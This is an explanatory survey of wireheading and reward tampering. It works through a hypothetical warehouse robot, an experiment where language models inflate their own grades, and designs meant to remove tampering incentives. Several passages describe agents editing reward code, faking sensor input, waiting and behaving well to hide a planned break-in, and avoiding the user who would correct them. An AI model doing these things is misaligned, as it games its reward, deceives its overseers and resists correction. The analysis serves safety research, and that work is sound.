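The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem in AI. In 2007, he was designing agents that could change any part of their own code, including the reward function.

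*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the register as large as possible, it does better by running a subprogram that increments the register than by playing chess. Omohundro thought the problem goes away if the designers state the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. A robot with such a goal would also protect it from changes, since a future version with another goal would win fewer games.

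On this view, wireheading is a design mistake that careful designers can avoid. But the talk did not explain how to give a learning system a goal about games rather than about a register, and Cohen and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can do this with reward alone.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats wireheading as a case of "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies its stated goal in a way its designers did not foresee. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* explains that animals also act in the world to reach internal states, but an AI with enough access to its own internals can change its states more easily.

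Omohundro and Bostrom considered whether a whole system would wirehead. Everitt and colleagues asked, for each part of the reward process, whether an agent with a given objective has any reason to influence it.

### Causal influence diagrams

They answered with causal influence diagrams, which draw a decision problem as points, called nodes, joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square node is a decision by the agent, a diamond-shaped node is a quantity whose total the agent maximises, and a round node is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

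An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. Without such a chain, the agent does not have the goal, however capable it is.

For the warehouse, let $A_1$ be the robot's action at step 1. At step 2, $D_2$ is the set of diamonds in the goal area, $L_2$ whatever is on the lens, $C_2$ the camera image, $F_2$ the program, $M_2$ what the manager believes, and $R_2$ the number in memory. The diagram then contains these routes from the action to a reward:

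| Route | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| $A_1 \to D_2 \to C_2 \to R_2$ | Brings a diamond |
| $A_1 \to L_2 \to C_2 \to R_2$ | Tapes a photograph to the lens |
| $A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2$ | Edits the program |
| $A_1 \to M_2 \to F_3 \to R_3$ | Tricks the manager, who edits the program |
| $A_1 \to R_2$ | Writes to the memory |

The designers care about $D_2$, but the robot maximises $R$, and only one of the five routes goes through $D_2$. The robot's objective doesn't favour that route, so if another brings more reward, a robot that maximises observed reward has an incentive to take it.

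A route in the diagram means only that an incentive is possible. The robot might lack the skill to edit the program, or it might gain nothing by doing so, as when the program already gives the maximum reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, and they use diagrams mainly to prove that a different design has no such goal. The diagrams also can't detect gaming, because carrying the same diamond in and out follows the same route as an honest delivery.

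A small change in the arrows can create or remove an incentive. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises reward. AIXI receives both its observation and its reward from the environment, with no arrow between them, so it would gain nothing by faking the observation. If a program computes the reward from the observation, as in the warehouse, an arrow connects them and the agent has an incentive to fake the observation.

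Everitt and colleagues illustrate the incentive in a version of their grid world where the reward function is itself part of the grid. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each $\Theta$ is −1 or +1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits a square that represents the user, the user corrects the function so that it rewards diamonds and penalises rocks. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values of $\Theta$ to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

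*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a variant where the agent can change the rules by pushing words around. A standard learning agent quickly discovered how to tamper with its reward, so it earned a high reward but did badly at collecting diamonds.

### How far ahead the robot looks

Whether tampering earns the diamond robot more reward than delivering diamonds depends on how long the tampering takes and how much the robot values later rewards. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 every 10 steps by delivering diamonds. Breaking into the computer takes 50 steps, during which it earns nothing. After that, it gets a reward of 1 at every step and delivers no diamonds.

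If a reward that arrives at step $n$ counts as $\gamma^n$, the two plans are worth

$$V_{\text{honest}} = \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}, \qquad V_{\text{tamper}} = \gamma^{51} + \gamma^{52} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{51}}{1-\gamma}$$

(Both values contain one more factor of $\gamma$ than the usual definition of the return would give, which does not affect the comparison.)

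| Discount factor | Honest work | Tampering | Diamonds delivered by the tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.05 | None |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 1.46 | None |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 59.9 | None |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot works honestly, because the rewards from tampering are too far away to matter. At 0.99, tampering is worth more than six times as much as honest work. The two plans are worth the same at about 0.9504. The reward function, the camera and the robot's abilities are the same in all three rows, so designers who tested the robot at 0.9 could see years of honest deliveries and learn nothing about how it would behave at 0.99.

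Without discounting, tampering brings more reward in any episode of at least 56 steps. The break-in takes nearly all of the first 56 steps, but the robot then earns reward ten times as fast.

Designers might respond by making tampering harder. At a discount factor of 0.99, tampering is worthwhile for the robot unless it takes at least 234 steps. At 0.999, the threshold is about 2,300 steps. In general, the threshold is about 2.3 times the robot's horizon, measured as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a longer horizon makes the same safeguard less effective even if the robot's skills don't improve. Everitt and colleagues also do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable.

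Even a high risk of being caught may not deter the robot. If it gets no further reward once someone catches it during the break-in, tampering is still the better plan at 0.99 unless the chance of being caught exceeds 84%.

Simulations confirm that agents that plan wirehead more consistently when they look further ahead. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates approximations to AIXI in small grid worlds that run in a browser. In one world, a tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the software handles safely, about $10^{16}$. Majha and colleagues added tiles that change the reward function or the observations instead. Their agents, which chose moves by searching through possible futures, sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead but took it consistently once they searched far enough ahead. Because the programmers had put the tiles within easy reach, these results are evidence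 about what such agents prefer, not about how hard it is to tamper with a real reward process.

A short horizon also protects only against slow tampering. If the robot could write to the memory in a single step, it would prefer to do so at any discount factor.

### What happens after tampering succeeds

Suppose the robot has broken in and now receives a reward of 1 at every step. Some people expect it to go idle, because its reward is already at the maximum and no longer depends on diamonds, so it seems to have no reason to do anything. Others expect it to keep acquiring resources to protect the signal.

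Cohen, whose agent would build a defence against comets, expects protection because the agent could still lose its future rewards. For the diamond robot, suppose that at each step there is a probability $\delta$ that someone repairs the memory and locks the robot out for good. Counting the current reward in full, the robot's expected return is

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's expected return is about 50 if the risk of losing the reward is 1% per step, 91 if it is 0.1%, and 99 if it is 0.01%. The maximum is 100. Capping the reward at each step therefore caps the return, but the robot stays below that maximum as long as any risk remains. Each further reduction in risk adds less to the return, but the robot may give up no reward to achieve it, because it still receives a reward of 1 at each step while it builds a wall around the computer.

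The protective agent thus differs from the usual picture of an addict. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, notes that controlling its reward would not impair such an agent's thinking as heroin impairs an addict's. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes a wireheaded AIXI as indifferent to all facts about the world except those that affect its own survival. The agent really has lost interest in diamonds, which is part of the appeal of the prediction that it would sit idle, but many facts about the world affect its survival.

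*Superintelligence 12* gives a similar argument for a goal that looks self-limiting. An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips and seems to have made them can still use resources to become more certain that there are ten. The summary also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", so a clever machine need not want to take over. That is true, but the argument about the signal doesn't assume a desire for power. The robot aims only for a high return, and controlling the people who might repair the memory is a means to that.

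*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI would behave before it tampers with its reward. The paper compares the AI to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and realises that it can take the fish, it has no more reason to do the tricks. An AI that understood how its training works could likewise conclude that all its past successes had one thing in common, a high value in a memory location. But people would stop an AI that they caught tampering, so the AI would do better to hide its intentions and behave well until it had a workable plan to take control.

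The diamond robot can sometimes get more reward by waiting before it breaks in. Suppose an immediate break-in has a 50% chance of success, and failure ends all reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted reward is about 30. If the robot instead delivers diamonds for another 50 steps while it studies the manager's habits, its chance of success rises to 90% and the expected discounted reward to about 36. The robot therefore waits, and during those 50 steps it looks exactly like a robot that wants diamonds.

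Bengio and colleagues describe tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, because the designers wanted the AI to learn their goals and it learned something else. They also call it the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise, because no other behaviour brings more reward. The two descriptions are compatible if "correct" refers to the reward the AI received and "mis-" to what the designers meant. But both depend on a further claim about what training produces, namely that the trained agent keeps trying to maximise the reward it anticipates.

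The prediction that the agent will idle does hold for some kinds of agent. If a policy-gradient learner receives a reward of 1 whatever it does, its average reward is also 1. The algorithm subtracts this average as a baseline, which leaves zero, so the parameters stop changing and the robot keeps whatever habits it had. It would guard the memory only if it had learned to by sometimes losing and regaining the signal, or if earlier training had taught it something similar.

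Another kind of agent might overwrite its estimate of the total return instead of the individual rewards. If that estimate is stuck at its maximum for every plan, the agent can no longer tell good plans from bad ones. But a planner would choose this only if it counted the overwritten estimate as success. If it compares plans by the rewards they will bring, it would rate disabling its planner as a bad plan whenever someone might later repair the memory.

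The better-supported prediction, then, is that a capable planner with a long horizon will protect the signal. How far it goes depends on the effort and risk involved. Fetching steel for the wall, for example, might attract the manager's attention and increase the risk the robot wants to reduce. *Superintelligence 12* lists short horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to fulfil as features that make large investments less worthwhile. A ceiling on the reward does help in one respect, because an agent without one could also want ever more memory to store ever larger numbers.

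### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a language model can set its own reward. They define wireheading as manipulating the measurement process instead of optimising the task. In their set-up, the model writes an answer $y$ and then gives it a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, which is used as the reward.

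They first prove what an ideal maximiser would do. If manipulation is always available and always brings a reward of 1, while honest work brings at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step, then manipulation is better by at least

$$Q(s, a_{\text{manipulate}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{task}}) \geq 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The discount factor has dropped out. The diamond robot needed patience because its break-in took 50 steps, but a model that grades itself can write a 1 immediately.

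Africa and Ting then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries. Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples per task, under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
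|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

The clearest result came from Llama on the summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, where the model's own grade counted as its reward, its reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic in the Selfgrade condition but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task and inflate its grades at the same time.

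Some of the grade inflation was unrelated to reward. On the summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade did not affect the reward. The link to reward therefore accounts for at most about 0.37 of the Selfgrade gap, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence.

Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. Part of the difference may simply be due to the maximum grade of 1. A model that is right 80% of the time can inflate its average grade by at most 0.20, while one that is right 5% of the time can inflate it by up to 0.95.

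These results do not show that either model wanted reward. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that compares each reward with a running average. Suppose a model gives itself 0.5 on half its answers and 1 on the rest. The average is 0.75, so the updates make grades of 1 more likely and grades of 0.5 less likely. After enough rounds, the model nearly always writes 1, whether or not it has any representation of reward.

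The same update also strengthens whatever summary came before a high grade. If the grades no longer depend on quality, good and bad summaries are strengthened equally, and nothing keeps them from getting worse. Training on a corrupt signal is therefore enough to explain a model with high reward and low accuracy. The proof about ideal maximisers implies the same outcome, so one cannot tell from the outcome which explanation is right.

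The experiment does show that a reward can lose its connection to the task even if the system does not aim to tamper with it. This matters for developers who use a model's judgements of its own work in training, although they usually constrain those judgements more than Africa and Ting did. Both models were small and could manipulate the reward just by writing a number. Breaking into a reward process is harder, and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which gave language models the chance to edit their own reward code, comes closer to testing whether models would do this.

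One could test whether the self-grading models wanted reward by telling them, without further training, that low grades now earn it. A model that wanted reward and believed this would start giving itself low grades, while one that only had a habit of writing 1 would keep doing so. Africa and Ting did not run this test.

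## Agent designs that value the state of the world instead of the signal

A diamond robot that plans to maximize reward tampers with the signal because its objective is the number of ones in memory, not the number of diamonds on the floor. Locks and encryption don't change that objective. Since about 2007, researchers have proposed agents with different objectives that would gain nothing by putting a photograph on the lens or editing the program. Most of these designs exist only as mathematics or as programs in toy worlds.

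### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's senses. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that changes what the world would have shown it into anything it chooses to see. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four plan like AIXI but maximise different things.

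The first maximises reward, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability $P$ that the box exists, and earns $\bar r$ per step on average without it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and doing without it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent whose honest reward is 0.5 switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box, and an agent whose honest reward is 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure.

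The second agent has a goal instead of a reward. It scores once, when its observations indicate that it has reached the goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. If three forged images would satisfy the goal and the real task takes 20 steps, forging gives a higher expected score as long as the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 131,072. The third agent scores by correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a sequence it can always predict.

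The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, is the only one that does not keep using the box. It scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

Replacing a reward with a goal therefore doesn't help if the goal is about observations. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box, but designers cannot direct it to a task such as delivering diamonds. Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs.

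They also point out that the reward maximiser only has to forge its reward and can still observe the world, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations. If something in the world could overwrite their code, these two agents would need real observations to protect themselves, so they might seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before replacing what they see.

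### A utility function to be learned

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaces the reward with a set of possible utility functions. The designers supply a rule that gives the probability of each one, based on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent values an action $a$ by

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible future history of actions and observations. The agent judges each future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future came about.

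The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged every future by its present mixture of goals, any delivery would be worth 0.5, and finding out first would lower that to 0.4. Under Dewey's rule, finding out first is worth 0.9, because the drone then delivers to the right place and judges the delivery by what it has learned.

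The inner sum depends only on $h$, so it is a utility function over histories. The designers have written that function indirectly, through the rule for $P(U \mid h)$. If the rule treats whatever the warehouse manager types as evidence, a robot that can make the manager type "rocks are fine" may gain by doing so. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing such designs by imagining a button that rewrites human brains and asking whether pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility.

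The post also finds that value learners work poorly when approximated. An agent that looks only ten steps ahead cares about the next ten steps, but one step later it will care about an eleventh. It therefore has a reason to alter itself to look nine steps ahead at the next step, then eight, and so on.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies when agents that learn their values have a motive to influence what they learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

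### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, keeps a fixed goal but changes what it applies to. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's hidden states, weighted by their probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $q$ is the learned model and $z$ a possible history of its hidden states.

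Suppose the diamond robot considers taping a photograph of a diamond to the camera. It predicts that the image will show a diamond, but the history $h$ also contains the taping, so it puts the probability of a real diamond in the goal area at perhaps 2%. If it delivers a diamond, the probability is perhaps 97%. The robot therefore values taping the photograph at 0.02 and delivering the diamond at 0.97, although the camera images look the same.

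Hibbard proves that an agent of this kind avoids the delusion box in a small example. The environment has three on-off variables that normally cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite its observations, but it would then lose track of the cycle and guess less accurately, so it leaves them alone.

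The agent has a motive to keep observing because its environment is random. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so, as Hibbard notes, it would place no extra value on further observations. He also concedes that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

The design also works only as well as the agent's model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, for instance by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

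Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add that defining a goal on states does not by itself prevent wireheading. The number in the robot's memory is part of the world's state, so designers could define a utility function on states that rewards that number. An agent with this function would use a delusion box as readily as any reward maximiser.

### Finding the goal inside a changing model

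In Hibbard's account, the designers do not know in advance what the agent's learned model will look like, so they have to describe the goal in other terms, such as text or pictures, and rely on a program to find the part of the model that matches. His example is a utility function that is 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Everitt and Hutter call this difficulty "ontology identification", citing Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*.

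Even if a goal matches something in an agent's model of the world, the match may not last when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

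His proposed answer is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and apply the old utility function to the result. The translation $\phi$ gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state, and a second translation $\phi^{-1}$ goes the other way. A program looks for the pair that makes each model simulate the other as well as possible. For every action $x$, it tries to achieve

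$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x$$

where $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new models' predictions of what $x$ does. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give about the same answer as predicting in the new model. The program applies the same test in the other direction and also compares what the two models predict the agent will see.

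De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and split the new middle cell about equally between those two old cells. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, as it should be.

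Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor, these are different cells. De Blanc's translation assigns a value of 1 to the cell second from the right and about 0.5 to the cell third from the left. The designers may have meant either cell, and the old goal doesn't specify which, so the agent's new goal depends on the translation.

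The diamond robot would face the same question if its early model had one category for diamonds and a later model had separate categories for mined and laboratory-grown diamonds. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent rewarded for its beliefs may also have an incentive to resist learning, because a change to the model that produces those beliefs could lead it to pursue something else later. The agent could preserve its current model, or let the model change and make sure that the reward function changes to match. Designing the agent to plan as if its current model would govern all its later choices can remove this incentive. That design doesn't restore the match between goal and model, so somebody still has to check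 the match after every update.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Schmidhuber proposed a simpler change for his self-modifying agents. The agent keeps its reward function but uses the present version to judge every future it imagines, including futures in which the function is different. Write $\Theta_t$ for the version installed at time $t$. At time $k$, an ordinary agent and Schmidhuber's maximise, respectively,

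$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Suppose the diamond robot's current function counts deliveries. A patient robot that maximised the signal preferred the break-in to making deliveries. The new robot predicts the result of the same break-in, applies its current function to the resulting warehouse, and finds no deliveries, so the plan scores zero. The edited program would give it a 1 at every step, but the robot doesn't use that program to choose its plan.

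The same calculation does not rule out the photograph if today's function takes a camera image as its input. The robot predicts that the photograph will produce an image with a diamond in it, and today's function gives that image a 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the design with Hibbard's, so that today's function scores the robot's beliefs about the warehouse instead of the image.

Their grid world shows why this can work. The agent can tape pictures of diamonds to part of its lens, but it starts with a clear view and can clear the lens again later. Tracking where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model predict future observations. If no possible observation ever revealed the difference between diamonds and glass, representing that difference would not improve the model's predictions. A reward function that interpreted the agent's beliefs incorrectly could also reward the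 wrong ones.

Changing the reward function creates another problem. An agent that expects the change knows that its future self will pursue a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid world where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, such an agent does not tamper with the function, but it avoids the user who would correct it and goes on collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues describe a second version, based on work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, which plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function. Its assumption about the future is wrong, but it allows the user to correct the agent. Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the function or about being unable to make deliberate ones.

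The correctable version has its own drawback, because it cares only about the current objective. A robot rewarded for rocks today might throw the diamonds into a river to make room, even if the manager has said tomorrow's job is diamonds.

The proofs also require that the reward function affects only the agent's choices. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The version that expects changes might also modify the function because the user's reaction could reveal something useful about the world.

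### Reward as evidence

Current-reward-function agents need a reward function they can apply to imagined futures. Often the designers have only a person who can say how good a result is after seeing it. In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u^*$, which it tries to learn and satisfy. They assume that a person sees the state $s$ and gives the reward $u^*(s)$, but that this reward may change before it reaches the agent.

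This is not enough to prevent wireheading. If the agent believes every reward $r$ it observes in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions with $u(s) = r$. The expected utility of the state is then $r$, so the agent is equivalent to one that maximises reward.

A chess example from Everitt and Hutter makes the failure concrete. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

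| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

An agent without further restrictions loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only $u_2$ fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

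Their remedy compares two predictions. The agent's model of the world, $B$, predicts what reward it will observe in each state. Its beliefs about utility, $C$, predict what reward the person would give there. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state the action could lead to:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

With the sensor fixed, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100%, while $C$ gives it one third. The rule forbids the plan. Losing with an honest sensor remains allowed, but its value is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In general, they prove that an agent under this rule values an action by its effect on the state, judged by the agent's prior beliefs about utility:

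$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The main attraction of the design is that the designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. Everitt and Hutter also tested it in a toy model with 20 states, in which the agent could leave its reward alone, invert it, or fix it at −3 or 3. A reward maximiser always fixed it at 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the new agent to choose only states in which its reward was accurate.

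The proof covers a single action and a single reward. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this outside small examples. In the toy model, they ensured this agreement by giving the agent two states that they knew were free of tampering.

The utility function "whatever number I receive", which is Cohen's proximal hypothesis, is a harder problem. No evidence counts against it, so the outcome depends on the prior probability the agent gives it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this probability may be too small to matter.

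### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a related design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. A person and a robot play a game in which the person's reward function determines both players' scores, but only the person knows that function. The robot learns about it by watching the person. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the person knows the plan's true value and can switch the robot off, letting the person decide has an expected value of 6.

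The robot may still be vulnerable to wireheading, even though by definition it cannot change the person's reward function and it treats its observations only as evidence. Its conclusions depend on a rule, supplied by the designers, for how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Everitt and colleagues stress that the robot cannot learn this rule from experience, because it never observes the true rewards. The usual rule is that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but evidence that a robot has tampered with does not fit this rule.

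Suppose a house robot's camera steams up in the shower, so that its owner's signals to come out look like signals to stay. The robot doesn't account for the steam, so it concludes that she wants it in the shower and stays there. If nothing she does in the kitchen bears on whether the robot should be in the shower, it never gets evidence that it is wrong. Its behaviour looks just like that of a reward maximiser that has found a short-circuited sensor.

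The robot in this example doesn't try to deceive itself. An agent with one consistent set of beliefs cannot expect new evidence to move its average opinion in a chosen direction, so it has no reason to arrange misleading evidence. Everitt and Hutter's rule imposes the same consistency on an agent that might lack it. The steamed-up camera leads to false beliefs, which the robot could correct with a better model of how observations can go wrong or with evidence from another source.

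Even if the evidence is good, the robot has an incentive to learn more about the person's goals, and Everitt and colleagues note that it might question the person by force. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

### Approval of actions the agent did not take

The proposal in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* changes the training procedure instead of the agent's beliefs. At each step, the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out the first and asks a person to rate the second, called the query. The update then uses the rating of the query:

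$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $k$ is the query and $\tilde d$ is the rating the agent receives, after any tampering. Ratings are meant to cover an action's long-term effects, so the agent considers only the current rating and does not plan for later ones.

Suppose the person rates the agent 1 for doing its job and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to the next rating. At first the agent does each half the time.

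| Action rated | Average rating if the agent also takes that action | Average rating if it draws the two independently |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

In the ordinary procedure, pressing the button raises the rating for pressing it, so training makes the agent press it more often. With independent draws, the button adds 5 on average to both ratings, so doing the job is still rated 1 higher on average. The paper proves that the decoupled update is, on average, the same as it would be without tampering.

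The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If, instead, pressing the button persuaded the person that pressing buttons is worth 10 and working is worth 0, the averages would be 5 for the button and 0.5 for the job. Training would then favour the button despite the independent draws.

In experiments using REALab's three-dimensional simulations, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided tampering and still did the task well. The ratings took no account of tampering, so the agents were not simply learning that the rater disliked it. But the ratings came from a program that always favoured the action with the best long-term result, and Cohen doubts that people would know which action that is. A version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, could also end up tampering unless it was corrected for how often the agent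 asks about each action.

### Short horizons

Another way to remove the incentive to tamper is to make the agent care only about rewards that arrive before tampering could affect them. The diamond robot would gain nothing from its 50-step break-in if it cared about only the next 40 steps. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) builds on this idea with BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), the agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator.

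BoMAI writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. It still maximises the reward signal, but only within the current episode. If anyone opens the door to the operator's room, the episode ends and the remaining rewards are zero. All the episode's rewards are therefore fixed before the agent's text could affect anything outside the room, so the agent would gain nothing from power in the outside world.

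In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it hands control to the mentor less and less often.

The agent also has to believe that outside events cannot affect its reward. Its experience fits both a distal model, in which the reward is what the operator types, and a proximal model, in which the reward is what the computer's memory contains. An agent with the proximal model might persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room that later alters the memory.

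To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues lower a model's prior probability by a factor $\beta$ for each unit of working memory it uses during an episode. At $\beta = 0.5$, using ten more units reduces a model's prior probability to about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

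This proof assumes that an accurate harmful model always needs more memory than the true one, because the harmful model has to track the outside world as well as the room. The supporting evidence is that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related to the assumption. BoMAI would also have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could run it.

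The operator's judgement is also a weak point, because BoMAI has a reason to give the operator convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could discover and fix this failure by trial and error. They suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier answer.

MONA, the 2025 method whose test world has boxes and a camera, trains an agent on each step of a task using only that step's immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the step looks for the future. Blocking the camera leads to reward only later, when another box goes in, so training doesn't reinforce it unless the overseer approves. In that world, ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that blocked the camera, and MONA did not. However, a MONA agent also misses good plans when the overseer doesn't recognize the value of their early steps.

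### Which designs assume a correct goal

Hibbard's agent and the agent that protects its current reward function both depend on the designers having specified the goal correctly. Hibbard's agent pursues whatever fits its specification, and the other agent also protects any mistake in its reward function. The version that plans as if its reward function will never change can start with a wrong one, as long as somebody corrects it in time.

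The remaining designs do not need a finished goal, but each needs some source of information about the goal to be right:

| Design | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Dewey's value learner | The rule for how evidence bears on each utility function |
| Value reinforcement learning | The person's reward before any tampering, and the prior over utility functions |
| Assistance games | The account of how people's behaviour reflects what they want |
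| Decoupled approval and MONA | The ratings, including their forecast of long-term effects |
| BoMAI | The operator's judgement of each answer |

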